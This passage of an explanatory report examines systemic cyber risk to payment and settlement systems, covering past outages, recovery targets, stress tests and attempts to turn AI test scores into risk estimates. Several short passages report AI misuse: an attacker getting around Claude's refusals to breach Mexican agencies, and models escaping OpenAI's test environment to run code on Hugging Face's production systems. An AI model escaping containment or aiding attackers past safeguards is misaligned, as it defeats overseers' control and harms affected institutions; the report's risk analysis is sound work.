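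The brokerage temporarily owed BNY $9 billion for unsettled trades. This was about 19 times its net capital (the money it had ready to meet claims), which IT Brew's *Ransomware hits world's largest bank, raising concerns about security of financial sector* (2023) put at $480.7 million. The brokerage's parent company in China supplied the cash. In a statement that Finadium reproduced, the brokerage said it had cleared the government bond trades of 8 November and the repo trades (short-term loans secured on bonds) of 9 November.

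The $9 billion was a temporary debt rather than a loss because the brokerage had a rich parent company willing to pay at once. A brokerage of the same size without one might have defaulted. An evaluator who knew only the brokerage's software and the attacker's skill could not have predicted whether it would default.

In January 2024, ransomware hit EquiLend, a platform for lending securities, and firms again resorted to manual work. The Star's *Latest cyberattack leaves US banks stuck with Excel and a headache* (2024) reports that staff at two major lenders entered some transactions into spreadsheets.

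### Accidents that stopped whole payment systems

Attackers did not cause the longest interruptions to large-value payment systems in recent years. The table covers CHAPS and two European Central Bank (ECB) systems: T2, which settles large euro payments, and T2S, which settles securities trades. The 2023 figures come from the Bank of England's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2022/23*, and the 2025 figures come from the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. Reuters' *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week* (2026) reports the most recent case.

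| Date | System | Cause | Interruption | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2023 | CHAPS | Corrupted database | 6 hours 20 minutes | All payments settled that day |
| 27 February 2025 | T2 and T2S | Storage hardware failure | About 10 hours (T2) and 8 hours (T2S) | Resumed after 6 pm, closed by midnight |
| 6 July 2026 | T2 | Software update | About 40 minutes | Some delays into the morning |

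On 27 February 2025, a storage component and its backup failed at the same time, which the supplier called unprecedented. ECB technicians first suspected a database fault and delayed switching to a second site while they ran precautionary checks. Contingency procedures got some critical payments through, but with both systems down, banks had trouble moving the collateral they needed.

The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* reports that the 2025 outage also affected people outside the banks by delaying salary and welfare payments. The T2S operator moved banks' deadline for settling trades in which securities and money change hands together from 4 pm to 10 pm, according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*. Some trades still failed to settle on time. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2025),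 said that national authorities did not expect securities depositories to charge the usual penalties for failures on 27 and 28 February.

The ECB reports that T2 still met its availability target for 2025, at 99.8% against a target of 99.7%, despite a second major incident in November. Ten hours are a small part of a year, so average annual availability can stay high even when a system was down for most of a working day. A finance-based threshold would need to be based on the length and timing of individual interruptions instead.

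The CHAPS outage was a failure of integrity as well as availability. A rare bug in a supplier's software corrupted a database at both of the Bank of England's sites. Staff restored a backup, but it contained the same corruption, so they had to find an earlier one. CHAPS should have opened at 6 am but did not start settling payments until 12:20 pm. The Bank extended the day by about an hour and settled 188,895 payments worth around £336 billion. The Bank missed the international two-hour recovery target but met its own tolerance, which requires critical payments to settle by the end of the day.

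Other systems that rely on the Bank's accounts had to keep working in the meantime. The Bank used a prearranged alternative to settle the sterling side of foreign exchange trades early that morning, because a delay could have affected other currencies. CREST settled securities trades with money generated inside its own system until staff safely restored its link to the Bank in the late afternoon. These arrangements were probably useful because they did not depend on the system that had failed.

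In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company said it was not a cyberattack. The fault was in individual firms' computers, not in a settlement system, so the incident cannot be compared with the other outages by hours of delayed settlement. It is relevant because organisations with little in common except a supplier failed on the same day.

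Accidents also account for most incidents in the wider statistics. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, of which only 10% were related to cybersecurity, according to NoCash. About a third affected more than one country. The total does not show how many separate failures occurred, because a single event, such as the February outage, can generate many reports.

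### Resilience or rarity

The absence of a systemic event could mean that the financial system is resilient. In nearly every case, people had a slower method that worked, and several independent protections took effect. If the provider's customers had been unable to phone in their payments, other banks could have borrowed more. If ICBC's brokerage had not had its parent's cash, BNY might still have absorbed the loss. The February 2025 outage is particularly strong evidence for this view, because the euro area's main payment system stopped for most of a day and the effects were mainly delays.

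But when the central system fails, as it did in that outage, no bank can send money through it, so reserves stay roughly where they are. An attack that stops a single large bank from sending payments drains reserves from the other banks. The attack on the service provider did test the effect of such a drain, but the affected banks sent less than 1% of Fedwire payments.

The alternative explanation is that severe, simultaneous attacks have been rare. The absence of a systemic cyber event so far is weak evidence against the possibility of a rare one. If such an event had a 5% chance each year, independently of other years, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 years without one.

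Accidents are also an imperfect guide to attacks. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that attackers can choose the target and the timing, and may want to cause as much disruption as possible. An attacker could strike on a busy settlement day and then interfere with the repair. Most of the known attackers described here were extortionists, who benefit if the victim survives to pay, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what a hostile state would do during a conflict.

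The accidents show that safeguards can fail together. At the ECB, a component and its backup broke at the same time, and at the Bank of England, the same corruption reached two sites and a backup. Manual methods also have limits. A bank that can phone in three payments at a time can make its most urgent ones, but if dozens of large banks did this at once, they would probably face long queues.

Losses from ordinary incidents may also be a poor guide to losses from the worst ones, because an average of past losses leaves out any catastrophe that has not happened yet. Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* that managing cyber risk means addressing the systemic risks from connections between firms as well as each firm's own vulnerabilities.

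The resilience explanation is convincing for outages that last less than a day, and for longer ones that affect a small share of payments. There is hardly any evidence either way about corrupted records at several major banks, or a week without a large provider. A regulator could reasonably use these past disruptions to check whether a simulation exaggerates the damage from a moderate disruption, but not to show that a severe one is unlikely.

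### The part played by AI

The ECB attributed the T2 outages of 29 June and 6 July 2026 to the same software update and said it had fixed the problem, Reuters reported. The outages came after Anthropic announced Mythos, but they were not attacks.

The attacks described above are too old to show what current AI models can do, so even if AI had no role in any of them, that would not be reassuring now. The latest, on EquiLend, was in January 2024, more than a year before any model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. The attack on the service provider happened before May 2022, when Kotidis and Schreft published the first version of their study.

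More recent evidence concerns cyberattacks in general. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), cites CrowdStrike's finding that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. The average time an intruder needed to move from one part of a network to another fell 65% over the year, to 29 minutes. These figures do not show how much of this increase in speed was due to AI, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. But faster intruders leave defenders less time to isolate a system before the damage spreads.

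Adrian and colleagues worry most that AI will make simultaneous incidents more likely, because attackers could find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it at many institutions before they fix it. Simultaneous incidents would strain the protections that worked in the past. A bank can phone in its payments whether a person or an AI model broke into its provider, but it also needs other banks that can still lend to it and a central bank that can answer all the calls.

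## Recovery time objectives and tolerances for disruption

Regulators have already set limits on how long a payment system should be out of action, and a finance-based threshold could use them. Under the international standard, a financial market infrastructure (FMI) should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. In the UK, the Bank of England expects the financial system as a whole to be able to complete critical payments on the date they fall due. These limits help define a bad outcome, but they are targets for defenders and do not depend on how capable an attacker is. The two-hour target is also in doubt for attacks that corrupt records, because an operator that resumes before checking its data can make the damage worse.

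### Four measures on one timeline

Operators plan for outages with several measures that sound alike. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a voluntary guide for FMIs, reproduces standard definitions of most of them. The CPMI and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) jointly set the international standards for FMIs. Their guide is not yet final, and they invited comments on it until 1 December.

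A recovery time objective (RTO) is the time within which an operator aims to have a service running again after a disruption. A recovery point objective concerns data. It is the point before the disruption to which the operator can restore its records, so it limits how much recent information the operator stands to lose. Maximum tolerable downtime is the longest total outage that the system's owner is willing to accept. It has to leave room for work recovery time, which staff need to check the systems and data once they are running again:

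maximum tolerable downtime ≥ recovery time objective + work recovery time

Owners usually also allow for the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

British regulators use the term "impact tolerance", which the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) defines as the maximum tolerable level of disruption. It resembles maximum tolerable downtime, but the Bank applies it to a service rather than a particular computer system. If banks can complete their payments by another route, the service may stay within its tolerance while the usual system is still down.

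Suppose a payment system that closes at 6 pm stops working at noon. The operator has a recovery point objective of 10 minutes, a recovery time objective of two hours for its computers and a maximum tolerable downtime of four hours.

| Time | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 11:55 am | The system makes its last copy of the records | Five minutes of data lost, within the recovery point objective |
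| Noon | The system stops | The outage begins |
| 2 pm | The computers are running again | RTO just met |
| 3 pm | Staff finish checking the records and accept payments | One hour of work recovery time |
| 4 pm | Payments continue | Maximum tolerable downtime would have run out |
| 6 pm | The last critical payment settles | Within an impact tolerance of the end of the day |

A system that settled £344 billion evenly over a 12-hour day, roughly the daily CHAPS total, would handle about £2.4 billion in five minutes. If it lost five minutes of data, the operator would have to reconstruct those payments from the banks' own records, because they were final when they settled.

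An operator can also meet one measure and miss another. In August 2023, CHAPS was down for far longer than two hours but still settled every payment that day. A system that stopped at 5 pm and came back at 7 pm would meet a two-hour RTO but miss a 6 pm settlement deadline, unless the operator extended the deadline.

### The two-hour standard

The two-hour figure comes from the *Principles for financial market infrastructures*, which the standard-setters published in 2012. CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022), a review of how operators apply these principles, quotes the relevant text and the stricter 2016 guidance.

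Under the 2012 text, an FMI's plan should ensure that critical IT systems can resume within two hours. The plan should also enable the FMI to complete settlement by the end of the day, "even in case of extreme circumstances". That phrase applies to the end-of-day deadline, but it is unclear whether it also covers the two-hour deadline. The 2016 guidance refers to the safe resumption of critical operations, and CPMI-IOSCO reads the guidance as applying both deadlines to extreme but plausible scenarios.

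The change from "systems" to "operations" could determine whether an operator meets the recovery time objective. The operator in the timeline had its computers running at 2 pm but accepted no payments until 3 pm. It would meet the objective under the 2012 wording but miss it by an hour under the 2016 wording.

The start of the two-hour period is also debatable. The 2012 text counts from the disruptive event. *Cyber resilience in financial market infrastructures*, a 2014 report from the Bank for International Settlements, instead refers to recovery within two hours of detecting an attack. If an intruder alters records on Monday and staff notice on Wednesday, they have already missed the 2012 deadline. They can still meet the 2014 one, but they now have two days of payments to check.

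The standard-setters' 2014 report found that extreme events might prevent FMIs from meeting either deadline. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) acknowledged that operators might have to work with the firms that depend on them to redesign their systems so that they could resume within two hours of an extreme attack. It gave operators twelve months to produce concrete plans.

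### What operators reported

In February 2021, more than three years after that deadline, some operators still had no plans to meet the two-hour target. For the 2022 assessment, 37 FMIs from 29 jurisdictions volunteered to answer 85 questions about their cyber resilience as of that month. CPMI-IOSCO found that a small number had no such plans yet, and called this a "serious issue of concern". All of them were working on plans, but some had no fallback if an attack made them miss their target. A small number of others had plans but recognised that these would not meet the target in an extreme attack. CPMI-IOSCO did not publish exact counts.

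Most of the 37 operators reported that they could recover in time. This is weak evidence that they could, because they assessed themselves against extreme scenarios of their own choosing. An operator that reported full readiness may have imagined a milder attack than one that reported a gap, a possibility CPMI-IOSCO itself raises.

The answers about testing give further reason for doubt. A large majority of the FMIs did not test the integrity of their backup data after a significant change to their systems. Most also tested their recovery plans without critical service providers or linked FMIs, although a real recovery could depend on both.

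CPMI-IOSCO could not follow up with the supervisors of the operators that lacked plans, because its assessors saw only anonymous answers. Operators may have improved a good deal since 2021. But the questionnaire in the 2026 toolkit still lets them answer that their two-hour plan covers a range of extreme scenarios "excluding those with data integrity issues", so CPMI-IOSCO presumably expects some operators to choose that answer.

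### The danger of resuming too soon

At a workshop in June 2021, operators said they would struggle to meet the two-hour target in some scenarios, such as when data is corrupted. They would then have to trade the accuracy of their records against the speed of the restart.

Suppose an attacker alters a payment system's ledger so that Bank B appears to have $8 billion more than it has. The operator restarts the system after two hours without noticing. Bank B pays the $8 billion to Bank C, which pays it on to Bank D, and both payments are final. By the time staff find the error that evening, three banks have relied on it. Staff can correct Bank B's balance, but the money has gone and Bank B may be unable to replace it. If they had found the error before the restart, they would have had only one false entry to correct.

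LCH's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* reports that links between business systems might protect against some hardware and software failures but are more likely to spread data corruption and complicate recovery. CPMI-IOSCO warns in the toolkit that a quick restart may also bring back the weakness that let the attacker in.

Delaying a restart also does harm. If payments miss the end of the day, the banks that expected them are short of money overnight, and the Fedwire simulations suggest that the shortage grows with each further day. The case for a slower restart is therefore strongest when staff have good reason to suspect that the records are wrong, and much weaker when a power supply has failed and the data are intact.

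CPMI-IOSCO keeps the two-hour target in the 2026 toolkit but adds conditions for a safe restart. Staff should remove the root cause of the incident and check that the restored systems and data are working and correct. They should confirm that the harm has not spread to connected firms, with help from a trusted third party. They should restart systems in isolation and, if possible, reconnect other firms only afterwards. In the meantime, the operator should try to keep at least some critical operations going for some critical counterparties.

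The toolkit sets no time limit for these checks, and CPMI-IOSCO accepts that an operator may not complete them in two hours. The operator should then consider completing the day's settlement by special procedures and postponing normal service until the next business day. It might settle the most urgent payments first, process some of them partly by hand, switch to a backup system or stay open late. It might also temporarily relax its rules, for instance by not requiring banks to supply money in advance. In practice, the end-of-day deadline therefore takes priority over the two-hour one.

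Settling payments by hand is a good fallback when the operator still has a reliable list of the payments due. If the attacker has corrupted the list as well, settling from it by hand is no safer than doing so by computer.

### Finding records that staff can trust

To recover from corruption, staff first have to establish when it began. They can then look for a copy of the data and systems from before the attacker arrived, which CPMI-IOSCO calls a "golden point".

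The golden point may be much older than the recovery point objective suggests. The operator in the timeline had a copy of its records from 11:55 am and expected to lose only a few minutes of data. If an attacker had been altering records since 9 am, that copy would be corrupt. The last clean one might date from 8:55 am, so the operator would have lost three hours of reliable data. Staff at the Bank of England faced the same problem during the CHAPS outage.

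Once staff have a golden point, they can "fix backward" by restoring everything to it and rebuilding what happened afterwards. They compare the FMI's records with those of its member banks, replay lost transactions and resolve any mismatches. This can take a long time, especially if the banks have not agreed in advance how to share their records. Staff can instead "fix forward" by correcting the live records and continuing from a point they do not fully trust. This may be the only practical choice if a full restoration would take too long, but it is best suited to limited corruption.

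Operators can prepare for either method by copying transactions in near real time to storage that has no network connection to the main system. They can also use write-once storage, in which nobody can alter or delete a record before a set date. Neither kind of storage helps if the record was already false when it was saved. A separate recovery environment, cut off from the main system and the internet, lets one team test backups while another investigates the attack.

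A more ambitious precaution is a non-similar facility, a backup site that performs the FMI's core functions with different technology. If attackers exploit a flaw in the main site's operating system, the same method may not work at a backup site that runs a different system. This variety could become more valuable as AI models get better at exploiting flaws in widely used software. But a second set of technology is expensive and complicated to run, may not provide every function, and has its own flaws.

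Even a bank with clean records may have to wait before it can make payments again. An FMI may disconnect a bank after an attack to protect its other participants. Before reconnecting, the bank may have to explain the cause, return its systems to a trusted state and prove that they are sound. The bank's computers could therefore be running within their RTO while its payments were still blocked.

### A week without a payment system

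When a fault affects only availability, staff can often switch to a second site that holds the same data. An attack that destroys data at both sites may force them to rebuild from bare metal, which means reinstalling everything on empty machines, from the operating system up, and loading whatever data they can recover.

The UK government plans for an attack of about this severity. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, an entry in the National Risk Register from before the 2026 edition, describes a sophisticated attack on a single FMI by a hostile state or criminals. The attack overwrites the data on the FMI's drives and encrypts both its systems and an available backup. The systems are unavailable for at least a week and partly unavailable for a few weeks more. Recovery could take months, and some data may be lost for good.

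A week is 84 times as long as the two-hour target and would normally include five end-of-day deadlines. Yet the government calls the scenario a reasonable worst case, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

This is hard to reconcile with the international standard, under which FMIs should recover within two hours even in extreme but plausible scenarios. If the week-long outage is plausible, an FMI should be able to end it within two hours. The best explanation is that the standard describes what operators should be able to do, while the risk register describes what the country should prepare for if they fail. The 2026 toolkit is closer to the register, since its questionnaire covers whether operators have considered disruptions of two or more business days and attacks that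 reach their backups.

Anyone estimating the harm from an attack would need to choose between these durations. Assuming that every FMI met its two-hour target would lead them to estimate little damage from almost any attack, while assuming a week's outage would lead them to estimate enormous damage, which would be far too pessimistic for most incidents.

### Tolerances for a whole financial system

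The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has set an impact tolerance for critical payments. It expects the financial system to be able to complete them by the end of the value date, even in severe but plausible scenarios. A one-hour outage in the evening could breach this tolerance even though a six-hour outage in the morning might not.

The tolerance covers the whole system because each firm can protect itself and still leave the system vulnerable. The Bank of England points out that firms depend on one another and may share suppliers, data or weaknesses. They may also protect themselves in ways that harm others. For example, a bank that disconnects from an attacked counterparty protects its own computers but may cut off payments that other firms need. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) also argues that defensive efforts by single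 institutions would not be enough.

As of 2024, the committee had set a tolerance only for payments and was considering others for vital services such as lending, deposit-taking and insurance. A single deadline for all of them would make little sense, since a day's delay to a large interbank payment could be much more serious than a day's delay to an insurance claim. A finance-based threshold that used only the payments tolerance would not cover the other services.

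The ESRB has developed a comparable idea for the EU, the systemic impact tolerance objective. It marks how much disruption to an important economic function the financial system can bear before its stability is at risk. This is closer to a systemic event than an RTO is, because it concerns the effects of an outage and not only its length. It is also harder to set, because authorities have to judge how much disruption the economy can absorb, which is harder to measure than the length of an outage.

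### The Bank of England's stress tests

The Bank of England runs stress tests to explore whether firms and financial market infrastructures (FMIs) could keep disruption within the Bank's tolerance. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* summarises the tests so far.

In 2022, providers and users of a UK retail payment scheme modelled a disruption to data integrity. The Bank concluded that firms should plan to soften the effects of failed payments, for example by giving credit, as well as look for other ways to deliver them. If a worker's wages missed their deadline, a temporary overdraft would prevent much of the harm by letting the worker still buy food and pay rent. The Financial Policy Committee updated its payments tolerance based on this test.

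The 2024 test moved to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. The Bank asked participants to model the impact of hypothetical disruptions. Participants supplied data and discussed in workshops how they would respond. The test looked at how the disruption might threaten financial stability through financial losses, operational problems and a loss of confidence.

The findings, which the Bank published in July 2025, were that firms needed to better understand their own role in keeping the system stable. They also needed to understand what disconnection involves, so that they could make risk-based decisions about their links to FMIs and keep services going.

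Another finding was that if a bank can make only some of its payments, the ones that matter most for financial stability may not be the ones that matter most to its customers. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, confirmed that the principle of treating customers fairly has a role in deciding which payments to put first.

These findings should help banks prepare, but they would be difficult to turn into a threshold for AI models. They concern firms' understanding and decisions. Like the Fedwire simulations, the test began with a disruption that had already happened, so participants did not have to estimate how likely an attacker was to cause it.

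The Bank launched its next test in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. The scenario involves disruption at a cloud service provider and other third parties, which could affect many firms at once. The Bank has also decided to extend its tests beyond payments and settlement. It will invite all systemic firms to take part in rotation, though participation is voluntary, and will include unregulated institutions as observers and advisers.

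The findings are due in summer 2027, more than a year after the launch. They may still be a good guide to how banks would cope with losing a cloud provider, but not to how easily an attacker could cause that loss, because AI models' hacking skills are improving too fast.

### Targets for defenders

In the 2026 toolkit, CPMI-IOSCO observes that defenders used to detect, analyse and fix problems over days or weeks, whereas AI-driven threats can now find flaws and produce ways to exploit them in hours. It suggests new scenarios and defences in response but keeps the two-hour recovery target, which has not changed since 2012.

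That is reasonable, because the targets reflect what users of the payment system need. A bank waiting for $8 billion needs it by the end of the day whether a criminal, an AI model or a failed storage device has delayed it.

An attacker's ability affects how hard it is to meet a recovery target. Operators have to prepare for plausible scenarios, and a more capable AI model may make more scenarios plausible. When the UK government estimates likelihood, it assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much faster. A recovery target includes no likelihood estimate that could be updated as threats change.

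An AI developer could still use one of these targets to define the harm in a risk threshold. But its estimate of the risk would depend on the target and the FMIs' defences as well as on the model. If regulators shortened the tolerance from the end of the day to four hours, the estimated chance of exceeding it would rise for every model, even though none had become better at hacking. If FMIs improved their backups, the estimate would fall.

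## Whether test results can be turned into a likelihood of financial disruption

Nobody can yet turn an AI model's test score into a credible probability that banks will miss a settlement deadline. Researchers have found ways to link test results to the harm from more common cyberattacks, but their estimates depend heavily on expert judgement, and the published examples do not cover payment systems. Jackson and colleagues, who recommend one of these methods, concluded in January 2026 that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities.

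The second premise of the finance proposal depends on that translation. A high-scoring model contributes to a missed settlement only if all of the following happen:

1. An attacker gains access to the model and gets past its safeguards.
2. Attackers use it against financial institutions often enough to have a real chance.
3. An attack succeeds against an institution that is defending itself.
4. The attack reaches a very large institution, or many institutions at once.
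5. The institutions fail to recover, or to find another way to pay, before the deadline.

Test scores are informative mainly about the third step, and only partly about that.

### Access and attempts

Attackers cannot always use the strongest models. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But such restrictions may only delay attackers. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) cites an AISI estimate from July that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. Once attackers can download a model of similar skill, the safeguards on the original no longer constrain them.

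The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the misuse cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was released publicly only in June, and foreign users then lost access to it for almost three weeks. Anthropic also cannot report misuse it didn't detect.

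The most detailed data on how attackers use AI come from an earlier period. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is closer to what an attack on a bank's payments would require.

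Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This does not mean that attacks became 1.7 times as likely to succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they had enough detail about, so the sample may not represent all attackers.

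The score also isn't meant to predict whether an attack will succeed. It adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Adding points is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but to estimate a likelihood, Anthropic would have to multiply instead, because an attack fails if any essential part is missing. The study also sorts activity by technique, which doesn't show how many of the attackers were interested in banks.

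According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A wide range of techniques used to be a sign of expertise, so this finding suggests that more people could now attempt a complicated attack.

The cost of an attack also helps indicate how many attempts to expect. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 cloud prices, that cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models.

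These are the costs per attempt, whether or not the attack works, so even a $50 attempt is a waste of money if the model never succeeds. In April, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network, which nobody was defending, in three of ten attempts, so each success would have cost roughly $17,000–$33,000.

Lower costs may not produce many more attacks either. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month in early 2025 and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. For someone hoping for that much money, a few thousand dollars is a minor expense. The risk of arrest may matter more to criminals, and a hostile state may hardly care about the price. Nobody has published data showing how the number of attempted attacks on financial institutions changes as the cost falls.

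### Success against real defences

Since the cyber ranges had no active defenders, the best evidence on this step comes from real incidents. Crisanto and colleagues summarise one in Mexico, where a single attacker broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took more than 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. The attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals.

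This shows that a model can help one person attack several real organisations within weeks. It is weaker evidence about banks, because ordinary precautions such as installing updates and changing passwords could have fixed many of the weaknesses. The account also comes from a security company, Gambit Security.

In the Hugging Face incident, stronger models used a previously unknown flaw to escape OpenAI's test environment, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to run code on Hugging Face's production systems. Crisanto and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. But OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and given them an amount of computing power that few criminals could match.

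Researchers cannot calculate a success rate from either incident, because they would also need to count failed attacks, which attackers rarely publicise. Victims may not notice a failed attack, or may keep a successful one quiet to protect their reputation. Even with a complete list of known break-ins, researchers could not tell whether attackers succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

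### The time available to fix a flaw

An attacker's chances also depend on how long a known flaw stays unfixed. The ESRB explains that software makers often get up to 90 days to prepare a fix before anyone publishes a serious flaw. Attackers traditionally then needed time to turn the flaw into a working attack. Frontier models can reportedly cut the period between a flaw's first use and its widespread use from weeks to hours. Crisanto and colleagues say that the earlier period, from discovery to first use, has shrunk from weeks to minutes.

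Cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from hours to minutes may make little difference. Suppose a bank takes 14 days to test and install a fix. If attackers need 21 days to exploit the flaw, the bank finishes a week before they do. If they need one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days, and if they need one minute, it is exposed for almost 14. Most of the harm comes from attackers becoming faster than the bank, and once they need only a day, further gains in speed add little.

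How quickly institutions install fixes therefore matters at least as much as how quickly models can attack. Much of the available data comes from companies that sell security services.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it | Sells security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws published per day | 10 in 2022–25, almost 20 from April 2026 | BIS staff, from a US government database | No |
| Critical flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% in 2024, 26% in 2025 | Verizon | Yes |
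| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 31%, now the most common way in | Verizon | Yes |
| Flaws that people will find in the next six months | More than in the past 30 years (a forecast) | CrowdStrike | Yes |

Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may overstate some threats to increase demand. Verizon's figures are still worth considering, but they need careful reading. If the number of critical flaws grew by half, organisations would have fixed about as many as before, even though the share they fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The figures also cover organisations of all kinds, and banks may be faster or slower than average.

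The ESRB warns that frequent, rapid updates to critical systems make accidental outages more likely, and a software update interrupted the euro area's main payment system in July 2026. A more capable model could therefore make a missed settlement more likely even if nobody uses it in an attack, because banks might have to install fixes before testing them properly.

### One flaw in many institutions

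The fourth step matters most, because financial institutions tend to use the same software and suppliers. The ESRB notes that a flaw in a widely used product could lead to a cluster of successful attacks, and that the extent of the cluster would depend on the product's market share. It believes stability has so far relied on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping.

A made-up example shows why overlap is important. Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, there will be one a year on average, and the chance that all ten firms fail in the same year is one in ten billion. Now suppose the only possible cause is a flaw in software that all ten use, so either all of them fail or none do. The average is still one outage a year, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is now 10%.

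A financial system could withstand the first pattern for decades, since the nine working firms could lend to the tenth or take over some of its business. The second pattern might cause serious damage, because no working firm would be left to help.

Harm is therefore not proportional to a model's score. ExploitGym gives every flaw the same weight, however many institutions run the software. If a model could exploit 50 more flaws in products that no bank uses, the risk to payments would hardly change, but the ability to exploit one more flaw in a product that most banks use might raise it sharply. Flaws of both kinds may be equally hard to exploit, so a test of skill cannot distinguish between them.

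Common software also has an advantage, because a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. Firefox's monthly count of security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Aldasoro and colleagues point out that firms may not look hard enough for flaws in shared code, because a firm that finds and reports one receives only part of the benefit.

Regulators would struggle to calculate how far a given flaw could spread. EU rules require many financial institutions to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that some institutions are exempt and that the registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components.

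There is hardly any AI-related evidence on the last step, recovery. Past outages show how long staff took to repair accidents, and operators have assessed their own readiness for attacks, but neither shows how recovery time changes with the attacker's skill. AI may also speed up recovery. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 events from a break-in at the company within hours, which would otherwise have taken days.

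### Bayesian networks and the phishing case

Jackson and colleagues propose joining steps like these with a Bayesian network, a diagram of nodes connected by arrows. Each node represents something uncertain and has a few possible states, such as low, medium and high. The arrows show which nodes influence which. A node with no incoming arrows has one probability for each state, while every other node has a set of probabilities for each combination of states in the nodes that point to it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

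The example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain information or get into a system. The nodes include how well the AI writes, how credible the message is, who the attacker is, how good the email filter is and how fast defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens the malicious email. The inputs would come from model tests, historical data, reports on attackers' behaviour, studies of employees and expert opinion.

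The defensive nodes are necessary because a filter can greatly reduce the success of phishing emails even when the attacker's writing skill stays the same. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, automated, personalised phishing emails persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms. If a filter worked that well on the personalised emails, and caught persuasive and clumsy ones equally often, only about 1.5% of them would both arrive and get a click, a 36-fold drop from the rate without a filter.

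A network has some advantages over a capability threshold alone. Its users can change one node at a time to see which matters most, or work backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes. Critics can challenge a particular arrow or number. The method can also work better for rare events than statistical techniques that need a long record of past disasters.

But Jackson and colleagues use the phishing network only to illustrate the structure, not to estimate phishing risk. They found plenty of information for small trial networks but say that extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. Some of it is hard to interpret. For example, recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between mid-2020 and mid-2025, but the count does not separate AI's contribution from other changes.

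Checking the result would also be difficult. One test Jackson and colleagues suggest is whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. Researchers could try this for phishing, which happens constantly, but not for a cyberattack that causes a systemic event, because there has not been one.

### SaferAI's nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the research group SaferAI, goes further and produces numbers. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and uses one formula for the expected damage in a year:

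expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, SaferAI divides the attack into necessary stages, such as getting into the network and moving through it. It then multiplies together the chance of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the one before.

The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using past incidents and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. A computer then drew a random value for each factor from these ranges and multiplied the values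 together, repeating this thousands of times to get a range for the total.

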